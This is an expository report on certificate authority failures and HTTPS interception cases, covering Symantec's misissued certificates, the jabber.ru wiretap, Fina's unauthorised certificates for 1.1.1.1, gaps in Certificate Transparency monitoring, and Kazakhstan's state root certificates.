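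The certificates for unregistered domains were the largest group but the least serious. They impersonated nobody, and the industry's common rules, the Baseline Requirements, had allowed ordinary certificates of this kind until April 2014. The certificates for other people's domains were more serious. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failings whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, traces the test certificates back to 2009 and describes issuing them as apparently common practice. Symantec blamed testers who had access to old issuing tools, and staff who skipped checks when a colleague made the request. It dismissed three employees.

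Symantec also maintained that none of the certificates had left its network, which Mozilla found hard to reconcile with their presence in public logs. It mattered more who held the private keys, because an impostor cannot use a certificate without its key. The logs could not show this because they contain no private keys, but Mozilla noted that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys.

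Sleevi was most concerned that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, or Chrome might show visitors a warning. Other CAs did not face this rule until April 2018. Google also wanted to know why Symantec had missed the certificates Google had found, and demanded an outside audit. The auditor had to check, among other things, whether Symantec's internal logs were reasonably protected against alteration and deletion, as DigiNotar's had not been.

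### The search for "test"

Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and "example". On 19 January 2017 he posted links to the suspicious ones on Mozilla's mailing list. His post, *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* (Ayer, 2017), began with four that Symantec had issued for example.com in July 2016. The domain's owner, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, told Ayer it had not authorised them.

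Ayer could not easily ask the owners of the next five certificates, for domains such as test.com, so he based his case on what the certificates contained. The fields for the applicant's organisation and location held entries like "1" and "12". Two covered the same eleven domains, from test.com to test11.com, most of which had unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. Censys, an internet scanning service, had never found any of the five in use. Ayer also listed examples from a large group of certificates for an organisation called "test" in the town of "test", Korea.

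Symantec had already revoked the certificates for example.com and test.com before Ayer found them, but their log entries remained, so he could still report them.

Other readers used the public records to check Symantec's statement to the press that it had already revoked most of the certificates when it learned of the problem. Hanno Böck, who wrote a newsletter on cryptography, counted 114 certificates for the organisation "test" and found that Symantec had revoked 62 of them in 2016 and 37 on the day after Ayer's post. He did not think this justified the word "most". Ayer then counted 101 and suggested that Böck had included some certificates twice, once as a precertificate.

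The logs did not show who had approved the certificates. Symantec allowed four outside companies to check applicants and issue certificates in its name, and the certificates did not identify which partner was responsible. Three of those for example.com had "Crosscert" in the organisation field, which pointed to CrossCert, a Korean company, but Symantec had to confirm that one of its partners was involved. Nick Lamb, a regular on the list, had hoped to recognise CrossCert's work by its country code, because the company's published rules allowed only Korea or a blank. But some of the certificates it had approved turned out to have Bangladeshi addresses. Symantec was responsible whichever partner had approved a certificate, because its keys had signed them all and the rules held it to account for its partners.

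### What the partners had not checked

Symantec (2017) reported on 26 January that it had traced 127 certificates to CrossCert, 21 from 2010 to 2012 and 106 from July 2016 onwards. Its software had flagged most of the recent orders because they contained the word "test", and had blocked them until a manager at CrossCert overrode the warning. Without consulting Symantec, CrossCert had started offering customers test certificates to try before buying. All of this came from Symantec's internal records and CrossCert's explanations, and nobody could have learned it from the public logs. According to Mozilla's list, Symantec also had no process for reviewing the overrides.

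The case grew when Symantec's auditors, KPMG, scanned CrossCert's certificates for suspicious ones and found twelve that Ayer had not reported. Six were false alarms, because the word "test" was part of a real company's name. Symantec asked for the paperwork on all twelve, and CrossCert could not prove that it had properly checked the applicant for any of them. In the discussion under Ayer's post, Lamb argued that the six were ordinary certificates found only by coincidence, so if CrossCert had no adequate records for them, it probably had none for many others it had approved, perhaps for all of them.

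Ryan Sleevi of Google and Gervase Markham of Mozilla asked Symantec a series of written questions about all four partners. The other three were Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. According to Mozilla, Symantec's only means of checking whether the partners followed its procedures was the reports of their outside auditors. These had serious gaps:

- CrossCert's auditors had not examined all the intermediates from which it could issue. They told Symantec that CrossCert had cut the list to save money.
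- Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.
- Certsuperior's auditors found an insecure network, an illegible statement of its practices, and staff without the proper clearance who had access to issuance.

Three of the partners had also issued extended-validation certificates, apparently without authorisation or the required audits. Symantec had discovered this earlier but not told Mozilla.

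Some of the evidence had been public for a year or more. Symantec's audit for 2015 noted missing reports from outside companies that ran intermediates under its roots. Mozilla had received the audit without objecting, and conceded that it could not now fairly punish Symantec for the missing reports alone. Mozilla also struck out a claim that customers could tamper with one another's certificates through Symantec's website links, because it had no compelling evidence against Symantec's denial.

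Symantec announced on 12 February that it would end the partner programme and do all the checking itself. Mozilla called this response swift and comprehensive.

### Was it 127 or 30,000?

On 23 March 2017 Sleevi published Google's proposal to sanction Symantec. Google claimed that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 over several years. Symantec replied the next day that Google's statements were "exaggerated and misleading" (CircleID, 2017). In the full reply, reproduced in the blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, Symantec insisted that the number was 127 and that no consumers had been harmed. It also complained that Google had singled it out when every major CA had made such mistakes.

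Google did not publish a list of the 30,000, but figures that Symantec gave Mozilla in April show where the number probably came from.

| Partner | Active certificates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Certisign | 13,521 |
| CrossCert | 10,603 |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 |
| Certisur | 2,935 |
| Total | 31,489 |

Google had evidently counted every active certificate that relied on a partner's checks. Its wording was too strong, since nobody had shown that most of these certificates were incorrect. Mozilla more carefully described 127 confirmed cases and further potential ones.

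Symantec's count of faulty certificates was too low. It had revoked the twelve certificates from KPMG's scan weeks before it wrote its reply. By its April answers, Symantec had reviewed 4,316 of Certsuperior's certificates and found errors in 228, about 5 per cent, which was more than it had previously admitted for all its partners combined. Most of the errors were undramatic, such as misspelt company names, an outdated name for Mexico City, and missing documents. But Symantec was judging the certificates by the partner's own records. Mozilla considered those records suspect because the audits had criticised some partners' practices. By then several hundred errors were known, and nobody could confirm that the rest of the 31,000 certificates were sound.

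The claim that nobody was harmed has some support. No victim came forward, and Symantec had revoked many of the test certificates on the day it issued them. Jakob Bohm, another participant in the discussion on Mozilla's list, argued that most of the 127 were genuine certificates with the word "test" in place of the customer's legal name, and that these posed no real danger to visitors. He considered the poor checks and missing records a more serious problem. For example, CrossCert had issued one of the 127 for dev119money.com, a domain that did not exist, because somebody had left out the dot after "dev". Any working check of who controlled the domain would have rejected the request. An impostor who asked for a certificate at the right moment might have got one.

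Google had also stopped trusting StartCom, a smaller CA, so Symantec was not the only CA it had sanctioned. A former StartCom customer complained about that decision in the discussion of the Symantec proposal. Symantec's case differed because it had promised reforms in 2015 and a similar failure appeared less than eighteen months later. Google also complained that Symantec had known of problems at its partners and disclosed them only when asked. That complaint holds whichever number is right, and it justifies a sanction better than the figure of 30,000 does.

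Symantec's most persuasive argument in *Issue T*, a response to Mozilla, was that mass revocation disrupts people who rely on the certificates and should be reserved for clear security risks. The company was already rechecking all of CrossCert's certificates as if they were new requests.

### Removal in stages

Google's first plan left Symantec in Chrome's root store. Chrome would phase out Symantec's existing certificates by accepting shorter maximum lifetimes with each new version, from 33 months in Chrome 59 down to nine months in Chrome 64. Symantec could keep issuing certificates valid for up to nine months. Chrome would also stop displaying the verified company name for Symantec's extended-validation certificates for at least a year.

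Some website owners complained that they could not work out when their certificates would fail, and others that it was unfair to suffer for their supplier's mistakes. One suggested starting with a mild warning instead of the error page. Google had considered and rejected this because browsers would still have sent login cookies and other private data over the suspect connections.

Google did not want to remove Symantec immediately either. Symantec certificates accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks Firefox recorded, although Google thought this figure overstated the effect of the plan. Some older devices accepted few other CAs. Google also worried that people who saw many error pages would learn to ignore them.

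The final plan of 27 July 2017 was simpler. From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject all the others. Unlike the first plan, this ended trust in Symantec's existing systems altogether. But the first rejections would come much later than Google had originally proposed, and Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, called the plan significantly milder. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, explained that Symantec had been obliged to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. A false certificate from before that date might never have appeared in a log, so the only protection was to reject all the older certificates. Logging had made CrossCert's practices easier to discover but had not stopped them, as 106 of the 127 certificates from CrossCert were issued after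 1 June 2016.

Symantec was supposed to hand over certificate issuance to an independent company by 1 December 2017 while it rebuilt its own systems. It chose DigiCert, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business, as Google announced in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Customers could get certificates from DigiCert's systems, and these would remain valid.

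Chrome carried out the plan in three steps, described in Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Version 65 rejected certificates the old systems issued after 1 December 2017, version 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, and version 70 rejected the rest. Chrome applied the last step to a small percentage of users first and extended it to everyone over several weeks, to give website owners who had missed the warnings time to react. Mozilla scheduled the last two steps for Firefox in May and October 2018. Browsers had removed DigiNotar within days of the public discovery, but Symantec's removal was not complete until nineteen months after Google's first proposal.

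### Who had power over whom

Symantec controlled its own account of events but not the log entries. Its 2015 blog post about the dismissals later disappeared from its website, and Sleevi had to cite an archived copy when he reminded the company of its promises. The logged certificates were signed with Symantec's own keys, and other organisations held copies.

Browser makers could punish Symantec by refusing its certificates, a power that did not come from the logs. That power also explains why Symantec answered so many questions. In January 2017, Sleevi told the company that, without timely information, it was reasonable to assume the worst.

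Symantec's size also gave it some power. A browser that rejected a third of the web's certificates on its own would have looked broken to its users, who could switch to a competitor. Markham had proposed that browsers reject the older certificates from 1 December 2017, but when Google chose April 2018, he noted that an earlier date for Firefox would mean taking this risk first and would need wider approval within Mozilla.

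Google had several roles in the case. It was the victim of the first misissued precertificate, ran one of the logs that recorded it, led much of the questioning, and decided the penalty in Chrome, the browser that mattered most. It was also Symantec's customer and a potential competitor. Its own CA, which served its websites, operated under a GeoTrust root that Symantec owned. The final plan exempted independently run and audited intermediates under Symantec's roots, and by April 2017 Apple and Google were the only companies left in Symantec's programme for such intermediates. The exemption had a technical reason, since both companies ran their own systems and had separate audits, but Google still benefited from a rule it wrote.

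Google invited public comment on its proposal through its usual process for changes to web features, then skipped the formal approval step and treated the matter as a product decision. Symantec could negotiate with the browser makers, but it had no independent body to appeal to.

Several facts weaken the suspicion that Google was acting only to hurt a rival. Anyone could check the log entries, DigiCert held a copy of the first one, and the second round of discoveries came from Ayer, who did not work for Google. Mozilla conducted its own public inquiry, dropped the charges it could not support, and reached much the same conclusion. Markham had wanted to act on the older certificates more than four months sooner than Google did.

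## Certificates that were logged but went unnoticed at jabber.ru and 1.1.1.1

Outsiders found Symantec's misissued certificates by searching the logs. But in 2023 and 2025, certificates that should not have existed were in the logs for months before anyone who could act on them noticed. An attacker used the first group to intercept traffic to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service. The second group was for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that millions of devices use to look up websites.

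### An expired certificate

jabber.ru began in 2000 and is the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open instant-messaging system also known as Jabber. According to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*, its administrators had moved it to Germany because of the risk of surveillance in Russia. Its main server was at the hosting company Hetzner. Two virtual servers at Linode, a subsidiary of the American company Akamai, offered a second route to it under the name xmpp.ru.

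On 16 October 2023 an administrator connected to jabber.ru and received a warning that its certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was current. ValdikSS, a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher, was one of several people who helped the administrator investigate. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, reported that the expired certificate was not on the server and used a different private key from the server's own. It appeared only on port 5222, one of the numbered entry points through which chat programs connect. Connections through port 5223 were normal.

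The investigators recorded the traffic at the server and compared it with what users received. The server sent its genuine certificate, but users received the other one. Somebody had put a machine in between that accepted the user's encrypted connection, read the contents and opened a second connection to the server. Tests from outside showed that this machine was in front of the server. A probe to port 5222 on a Linode server arrived after 13 network hops, while a probe to another port on the same server took 14. The extra machine was answering connections to port 5222 itself and passing all other traffic to the server.

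The attacker could do anything a logged-in user could, including reading contact lists and stored messages and sending messages in the user's name. End-to-end encryption protected only people who had checked each other's keys. The interception stopped soon after the investigators began their network tests on 18 October and wrote to both hosting companies, but the extra machine stayed in front of at least one Linode server.

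### Why the CA signed

Let's Encrypt had issued the attacker's certificates, and its check had worked as designed. The CA typically asks an applicant to put a file on the web server at the domain's address, or to add an entry to the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. In *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, one participant pointed out that passing this check shows only that the applicant can currently change the DNS records or answer at the address they point to.

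Anyone who controls the network in front of a server can reply in its place. The attacker could have requested a certificate for jabber.ru, intercepted the CA's test connection before it reached the server, and returned the expected file. ValdikSS did not establish which test the attacker had passed, but the attacker's certificates covered only the main names, while the genuine ones covered every address under jabber.ru or xmpp.ru. Let's Encrypt issues the broader kind only to applicants who can change the DNS records, so the difference fits an attacker who controlled the traffic but not the DNS.

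In *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, Hugo Landau explained how RFC 8657, a standard he wrote, could have prevented the attack. Under this standard, a domain's owner publishes a DNS record naming the one CA account that may obtain certificates for the domain. An interceptor would then also need that account's private key. The owner must also sign the DNS records, or the interceptor could falsify the record on its way to the CA. Landau conceded that a government might still force a DNS provider, a domain registry or the CA to cooperate.

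### What the logs added

Once the investigators knew that somebody else held a certificate for jabber.ru, they searched the logs using crt.sh, a public search service run by the CA Sectigo. They found six certificates that none of jabber.ru's servers had requested.

| Names covered | Valid from (2023) | Valid until | Used in the interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| jabber.ru | 18 April | 17 July 2023 | unknown |
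| jabber.ru and xmpp.ru | 25 April, 05:46 | 24 July 2023 | unknown |
| jabber.ru and xmpp.ru | 25 April, 06:04 | 24 July 2023 | yes |
| jabber.ru | 18 July, 12:38 | 16 October 2023 | yes |
| xmpp.ru | 18 July, 12:49 | 16 October 2023 | yes |
| xmpp.ru | 13 October | 11 January 2024 | yes |

The crt.sh record numbers in ValdikSS's report rise in the same order as these start dates. Because crt.sh numbers records as it collects them, it very probably recorded each certificate around the time of issue. Anyone who searched it for jabber.ru from April onwards could therefore have found the evidence.

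Outside the logs, the earliest evidence dated from July. The Hetzner server lost its network connection for 19 seconds on 18 July, around the time the attacker obtained two of the certificates. On 21 July, an outside scanning service recorded one of the April certificates on the Linode servers. ValdikSS considered the interception confirmed for the 90 days from 21 July to 19 October, and possible from 18 April. The logs cannot establish whether interception took place in the first three months, because an entry is evidence that a certificate existed but not that anyone used it.

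The attacker renewed the xmpp.ru certificate on 13 October but not the one for jabber.ru, which expired three days later. If the attacker had renewed both, users would have kept connecting without a warning. Anyone watching the logs for certificates naming jabber.ru could have raised the alarm 181 days before the error message appeared. ValdikSS's list of precautions begins with subscribing to a monitoring service.

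A more careful attacker might have left no log entry. Landau noted that CAs did not then have to log certificates under the Baseline Requirements, and that some sold unlogged ones on request. Most chat programs would probably have accepted an unlogged certificate, because they do not check for SCTs. Participants on the forum thought one would be hard to get from Let's Encrypt but easier to get from other CAs. Chrome's rule of June 2026 should have made such certificates harder to get.

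### Lawful interception or intrusion

ValdikSS believed that German police had required Hetzner and Linode to set up the interception. The investigators had searched the server's logs, program files, running processes and memory and found no sign of a break-in. At Linode, the affected servers could not reach neighbouring machines that were reachable from outside, which suggested that someone had moved the affected servers to a separate part of the network. An outsider would have had to make such changes inside two companies, which ValdikSS called "much harder to believe but not entirely impossible".

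Landau also thought a German state operation likely, perhaps together with another country. But a commenter signing as Vesselin Bontchev on Schneier on Security's *Messaging Service Wiretap Discovered through Expired TLS Cert* (2023) considered an intrusion much more likely. Snikket, another XMPP provider, wrote in *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* that it was not clear who had intercepted the traffic or why.

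The Record asked Hetzner, Linode and the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, for comment, and none had replied when it published its story. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company under a legal order would probably not be allowed to admit it. ValdikSS's explanation accounts more easily for changes at two separate companies, but nobody in a position to know confirmed either explanation. The log entries cannot settle the question because they contain the domain, the key and the dates, but not who applied for the certificates.

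### Test certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1. Devices that send it encrypted queries often connect directly to that address, because they cannot look up a name before reaching a DNS service. The service's certificate therefore has to contain the address. An impostor who had a certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could redirect a user's traffic could read the user's queries and send back false addresses for websites.

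Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina (Financijska agencija) issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists them all. Each was issued for a year and also covered other names, mostly unregistered, such as test11.hr. One named a fictional company, TEST D.D., as the owner. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes of issue. The other seven stayed valid for between nine and 103 days, and three were still valid when the public learned of them.

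Fina said its staff had issued the certificates to test its production system and had entered the address by mistake. It told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse in historical routing records for 1.1.1.1, but an attacker close to a user could have intercepted that user's connection without leaving a trace Cloudflare could see.

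Fewer people were at risk than with DigiNotar. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate security, noted that only browsers and applications that rely on the Windows root store, such as Microsoft Edge, were exposed. Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates in the logs, but any of them could be for any address.

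Chrome's logging requirement did not apply to Fina, which was outside Chrome's root store, and the Baseline Requirements did not require logging either. Most DNS programs do not check whether a certificate was logged. Fina logged the test certificates anyway, and Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". That description is fair, because Fina later acknowledged that it had not logged 33 valid certificates of a kind used by payment services.

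### Three failures at Cloudflare

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the 1.1.1.1 certificates, because it operates its own logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing them. Its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even where alerts worked, the company had too many names and ordered too many certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

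Someone posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first entry appeared in the logs. Early the next morning, Cloudflare received a report through its channel for security researchers, but staff misfiled it. They misfiled another report the following day. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which declared an incident at 12:08, about 31 hours after the first direct report.

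Nine hours after being contacted, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them early on 4 September. Cloudflare could not have blocked or revoked the certificates itself, so even an immediate alert would not have protected anyone until Microsoft or Fina acted.

Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, posted the serial numbers of the three valid certificates on Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September. Ben Wilson of Mozilla replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina, but invited the company to file a report anyway. Other readers of the list then found more in Fina's log entries. Christopher Kunz noticed a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address. With "a glance" through Censys, a participant called Wayne found certificates for private network addresses, names with spaces in them and bare machine names that cannot exist on the public internet. Two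 weeks later, Zhang pointed out that Fina had still not revoked the certificates Wayne found.

### Fina's own checks

Perincic gave Fina's account in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* on Mozilla's public bug tracker and answered questions there into 2026. He counted thirteen certificates, twelve for Cloudflare's address and one for Oracle's. Fina's published rules had allowed staff to issue test certificates from the production system since 2019, but the rules did not specify which addresses a test certificate could contain or when staff had to revoke it.

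Fina periodically checked a sample of its certificates, but the sample left out the test certificates because no customer had ordered them. A test like DigiNotar's, which looked for certificates that no customer had ordered, would have found them all. Perincic attributed the omission to oversight, and the gaps in procedure and training partly to staff turnover.

Many CAs lint each certificate before signing it, meaning they run a program that checks its format against the rules. Fina did not lint its certificates because it read the rules as requiring a check before signing, and its software could produce only signed precertificates. Linting would have caught the malformed names but not 1.1.1.1, which is a valid address.

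Perincic proposed running the check on signed precertificates in the meantime. If one failed, Fina would revoke it without logging it. That would protect users from a faulty certificate but also hide Fina's mistakes from the public. Outsiders had discovered the extent of Fina's problems only because its mistakes were in the logs.

Fina was slow to answer. In September, Wilson asked how staff had issued the test certificates and what Fina would change, and more than a month later another participant had to ask when the reply would come. At the request of Croatia's supervisory authority, Fina hired an auditor it had not used before, which delivered its report in February 2026. Fina's earlier auditors had examined it every year and missed the problem. Unmitigated Risk argued that enough audits should eventually have included at least one of these certificates unless Fina had concealed them,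 and that an oversight by the auditors was more likely than concealment.

The same post pointed out that attackers can also use public logs to find the CAs that make the most mistakes and choose the weakest one that Windows still trusts. The author nevertheless wanted more logging, since nobody would otherwise have seen many of these errors, and logging may have deterred an unknown number of attackers.

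### Reading every entry

A single search could have found the jabber.ru certificates, and the same is true of Fina's. Continuous monitoring is harder, because a monitor has to read every log that browsers accept and recognise every form a name can take.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, measured how much data monitors had to process. By October 2018, the 50 active logs for publicly trusted certificates held about 2.77 billion entries, which would have filled 15.31 terabytes. From June of that year they grew by almost 7.8 million entries a day, or about 44 gigabytes. Many entries were duplicates from different logs, but even the smallest set of logs that a monitor needed to follow produced about 28 gigabytes a day. Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary domain owners could not monitor the logs themselves. By 2022 the logs were receiving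 about 15 million entries a day. Even with static logs, a monitor has to download and search all the entries in the logs it follows.

Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service. Li and colleagues tested the five services that offered searches at the time, using 6,000 websites and about three million certificates. None returned a complete list for every site, and for some sites even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reported that between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of relevant certificates were missing from the results.

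These figures need some caution. Li and colleagues collected most of their data on one day in October 2018, and several services have changed since. They also counted certificates for subdomains as relevant, and they tested searches rather than the alerts that an owner who wants a warning would subscribe to. But an attacker needs only one kind of certificate that a service reliably misses. Sun and colleagues found that one service, Entrust Search, was case-sensitive. A false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would work in a browser, which ignores case, but would not appear when Facebook's staff searched for the name in lowercase.

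The services also typically index entries by domain name. A certificate stores IP addresses in a separate field, so a service designed around domain names can easily miss them. Cloudflare did not explain the fault in its monitor, but this may well have been the cause.

### Knowing which entries are wrong

Cloudflare could have detected the false certificates by raising an alarm whenever a CA it did not use issued a certificate for one of its addresses. This rule would have caught all twelve of Fina's certificates and produced few false alarms. It would fail if an attacker used the same CA as the owner, which is easy when Let's Encrypt accounts for nearly half of the unexpired precertificates in the logs, according to Unmitigated Risk.

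The more reliable method is to compare keys. Each log entry contains the certificate's public key, and the owner knows which keys its servers have generated. Any certificate with another key is suspect, whichever CA signed it. This comparison would have been simple for jabber.ru, which had a few servers and a script that renewed certificates. A company like Cloudflare needs an up-to-date inventory of every key across many teams and suppliers to do the same. Landau asked for services that would notify owners only of certificates they had not requested. He also thought many volunteer-run sites could not afford Cert Spotter, the main alerting service, although its software is open source and they could run it themselves.

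Some false certificates name a domain or address that has no owner to complain. Nobody owned test11.hr when Fina issued certificates for it, and nobody can own a private network address. Only people who study CAs' behaviour out of general interest would look for these certificates, as Ayer did with Symantec and Wayne with Fina. Microsoft had a stronger reason to look, because it had chosen to trust Fina on its customers' behalf. Unmitigated Risk argued that a company with such a broad root store should fund automated searches of the logs for misuse. Such searches would miss any unlogged certificates, and Cloudflare recommended that root stores require every CA in them to log its certificates.

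### Checking the monitors

A domain owner who receives no alert from a monitoring service cannot directly tell whether there are no false certificates or the service missed one. Auditors check the logs, but Sun and colleagues knew of no mechanism in Certificate Transparency to check the monitors. They built a program called a watcher, which searches for the same domain on several services, merges the results and flags any service whose list differs. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and further experiments, it found 14 design or implementation problems in six services.

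The method assumes that at least one service will have each certificate, which Sun and colleagues considered very likely. In the earlier study, however, even the five services combined probably missed certificates for some domains. If all the services miss a certificate for the same reason, the watcher will miss it too.

Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed changing the logs so that owners could verify the notifications a service sends them without reading the whole log. More recently, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposed that monitors issue signed receipts. If a monitor had given a receipt for a false certificate and never warned the owner, the receipt would prove its failure. The owner would first need to obtain the receipt. The user's software might forward it, but the paper concedes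 that there is no straightforward way to ensure this. In the jabber.ru case, every user's chat program would have needed this forwarding function.

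## Governments that add their own trusted authorities

Whoever intercepted jabber.ru used certificates from a CA that browsers trusted, which left evidence in the public logs. A government can bypass the logs if its citizens' software trusts a CA that answers to the state. Kazakhstan told people to install such a CA's root certificate themselves. Russia created a national CA that domestic browsers accept, and the European Union passed a law requiring browsers to recognise certificates from state-supervised providers.

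### Interception in Kazakhstan

Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, traced the scheme to November 2015, when a change in the law required internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on traffic to and from other countries. Several organisations sued, and the plan was not implemented. At about the same time, the government asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox, which would have spared citizens from installing it themselves. Mozilla refused. A spokesperson told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the certificate authority lacked the required audits and that there was evidence its certificate was being used for interception.

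On 17 July 2019 the providers began telling customers to install a root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network on every device. The mobile company Tele2 warned by text message that people without it would have problems reaching some sites. A device with the root installed would accept any certificate signed with the root's key.

A browser opening an encrypted connection sends the name of the site in plain text, so that a server hosting several sites can return the right certificate. Equipment inside Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, read this name. If the site was on its target list, the equipment fetched the server's real certificate, copied the names into a new certificate with a different key, and sent the new one to the user. It could then decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on, while the user's browser displayed the usual lock icon.

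Sundara Raman and colleagues found that the interception equipment reacted to connections from either direction, so they could test it from North America. They connected to an ordinary web server in Kazakhstan and asked for facebook.com. If a Qaznet certificate came back, the connection had passed through the equipment. Testing from abroad also meant they did not have to involve people in Kazakhstan, who might have faced legal trouble.

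The researchers tested 6,736 servers. Interception affected 459 of them (about 7 per cent) in the test from North America and 1,598 (24 per cent) in a test from inside Kazakhstan. Every affected route ran through Kazakhtelecom. The percentages measure routes to servers, so they are only a rough guide to how many people the scheme reached. The researchers asked some of the targeted companies how many users it had affected, but none could share data.

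Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered the interception. Twenty belonged to Google, seven to Facebook and seven to the Russian company Mail.Ru, and Twitter was among the other three. The researchers suspected surveillance, which fits a list made up mostly of mail, messaging and social networks better than the providers' explanation that the certificate would protect customers from fraud, hacking and illegal content. The researchers found no sign that the equipment altered pages, but could not rule it out.

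Installing the root was formally optional. But most of the targeted sites instruct browsers never to connect without a valid certificate, so users without the root could not click past the warning. They had to either install it and let the government read the connection or lose access to the site. The system ran on and off for 21 days until the government switched it off on 7 August. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the government called the exercise a successful pilot and said the system might return.

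### Why the logs were no help

Certificate Transparency could not have prevented this, because Chrome exempts locally installed roots from its log requirement. According to Chromium's documentation, logs also do not accept certificates from such CAs, so Kazakhstan could not have recorded its certificates in the usual logs.

*Certificate Transparency for Untrusted CAs* (Smith, 2016) announced a separate Google log for roots that browsers no longer trusted or did not yet trust. Such a log can collect evidence, but browsers do not reject a certificate for being absent from it, so a CA that wants to stay out has no reason to submit its certificates.

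Log entries would have added little in any case, because Kazakhstan had announced its root certificate to the whole country by text message, and the CA responsible for revoking the certificates was working for the interceptor.

Browsers have practical reasons for exempting installed roots. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that developers use them to inspect their own software's connections, and companies use them to monitor traffic on their networks. Chromium's developers had also defended a similar exemption for key pinning, an older safeguard in which a browser accepted only particular keys for a site. ipsec.pl's *Controversial HTTP Public Key Pinning bypass* quotes their reasoning that interception through an installed root works only on a machine "already under the control of the person who controls the proxy". An employer who controls a computer could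 also replace its browser, so a stricter browser check would achieve little.

This reasoning suits an office computer but not a phone in Kazakhstan. The government there controlled the network, not the phone, and used that control to make the phone's owner change the settings.

Sundara Raman and colleagues recommended that browsers show an unobtrusive sign whenever a connection depends on an installed root. Adrienne Porter Felt of Google had considered a similar idea in *Feature to warn about possible SSL snooping*, a 2016 discussion on a Chromium mailing list. She thought a warning would be "overkill", because a huge share of users had intentionally installed software that intercepts every connection, and a proxy could be made to stay hidden anyway. Her objection is strong against an alarming message, but a quiet sign might still have helped people in Kazakhstan who had installed the root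 because their provider described it as a security measure.

Extending the log requirement to installed roots would cause problems, as Chrome 99 for Android showed on a small scale. Android stores user-added certificates separately from system certificates, and most apps trust only the system store. Developers who want to inspect an app's traffic therefore add their own root to that store. HTTP Toolkit, which makes debugging software, found that Chrome 99 applied its log requirement to these roots, which broke the debugging tools. Desktop Chrome did not apply the requirement to installed roots.

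### Blocking one root after another

On 21 August 2019 Google and Mozilla blocked the Qaznet root, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Google added it to the list of blocked certificates that Chrome downloads and to Chromium's source code, so that other browsers built on that code would block it too. Apple also acted, according to EFF. Mozilla usually lets users override its decisions by importing a root. Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explained that it made an exception because people there had no "meaningful choice" about installing this one.

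The government had switched off the system two weeks earlier, so the block protected nobody from the first round of interception. But it prevented the government from using the same root again.

In December 2020 Kazakhstan's government tried a different root certificate in the capital, Nur-Sultan, during what it called a cyber exercise. Slashdot's *Kazakhstan's Government Begins Intercepting HTTPS Traffic In Its Capital* (2020), summarising a ZDNet report, said that residents could not reach Google, YouTube or Netflix without installing it. At a briefing, Ramil Bektemirov, a representative of the State Technical Service, confirmed the interception and said that without it the authorities could not find prohibited content in encrypted traffic. Erwin and Wilson (2020), in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*, announced that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would all block the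 new root.

The government then issued more roots. In *Add the regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL*, an entry on Mozilla's bug tracker, Wilson asked colleagues to add a regenerated root to Firefox's blocklist, and later filed another request for the next one. *Kazakhstan*, a study by OONI, whose volunteers measure internet censorship, lists the roots by name.

| Root certificate | Valid from | Use and response |
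|---|---|---|
| Root in Kazakh, "main certification centre" | July 2015 | Mozilla refused to include it |
| Qaznet Trust Network | February 2016 | Interception in July and August 2019; browsers blocked it that August |
| Information Security Certification Authority CA | February 2020 | Interception in December 2020; browsers blocked it that month |
| Information Security Certification Authority (several roots) | February 2020 | Interception between 2021 and 2024; Mozilla blocked the roots that OONI identified |

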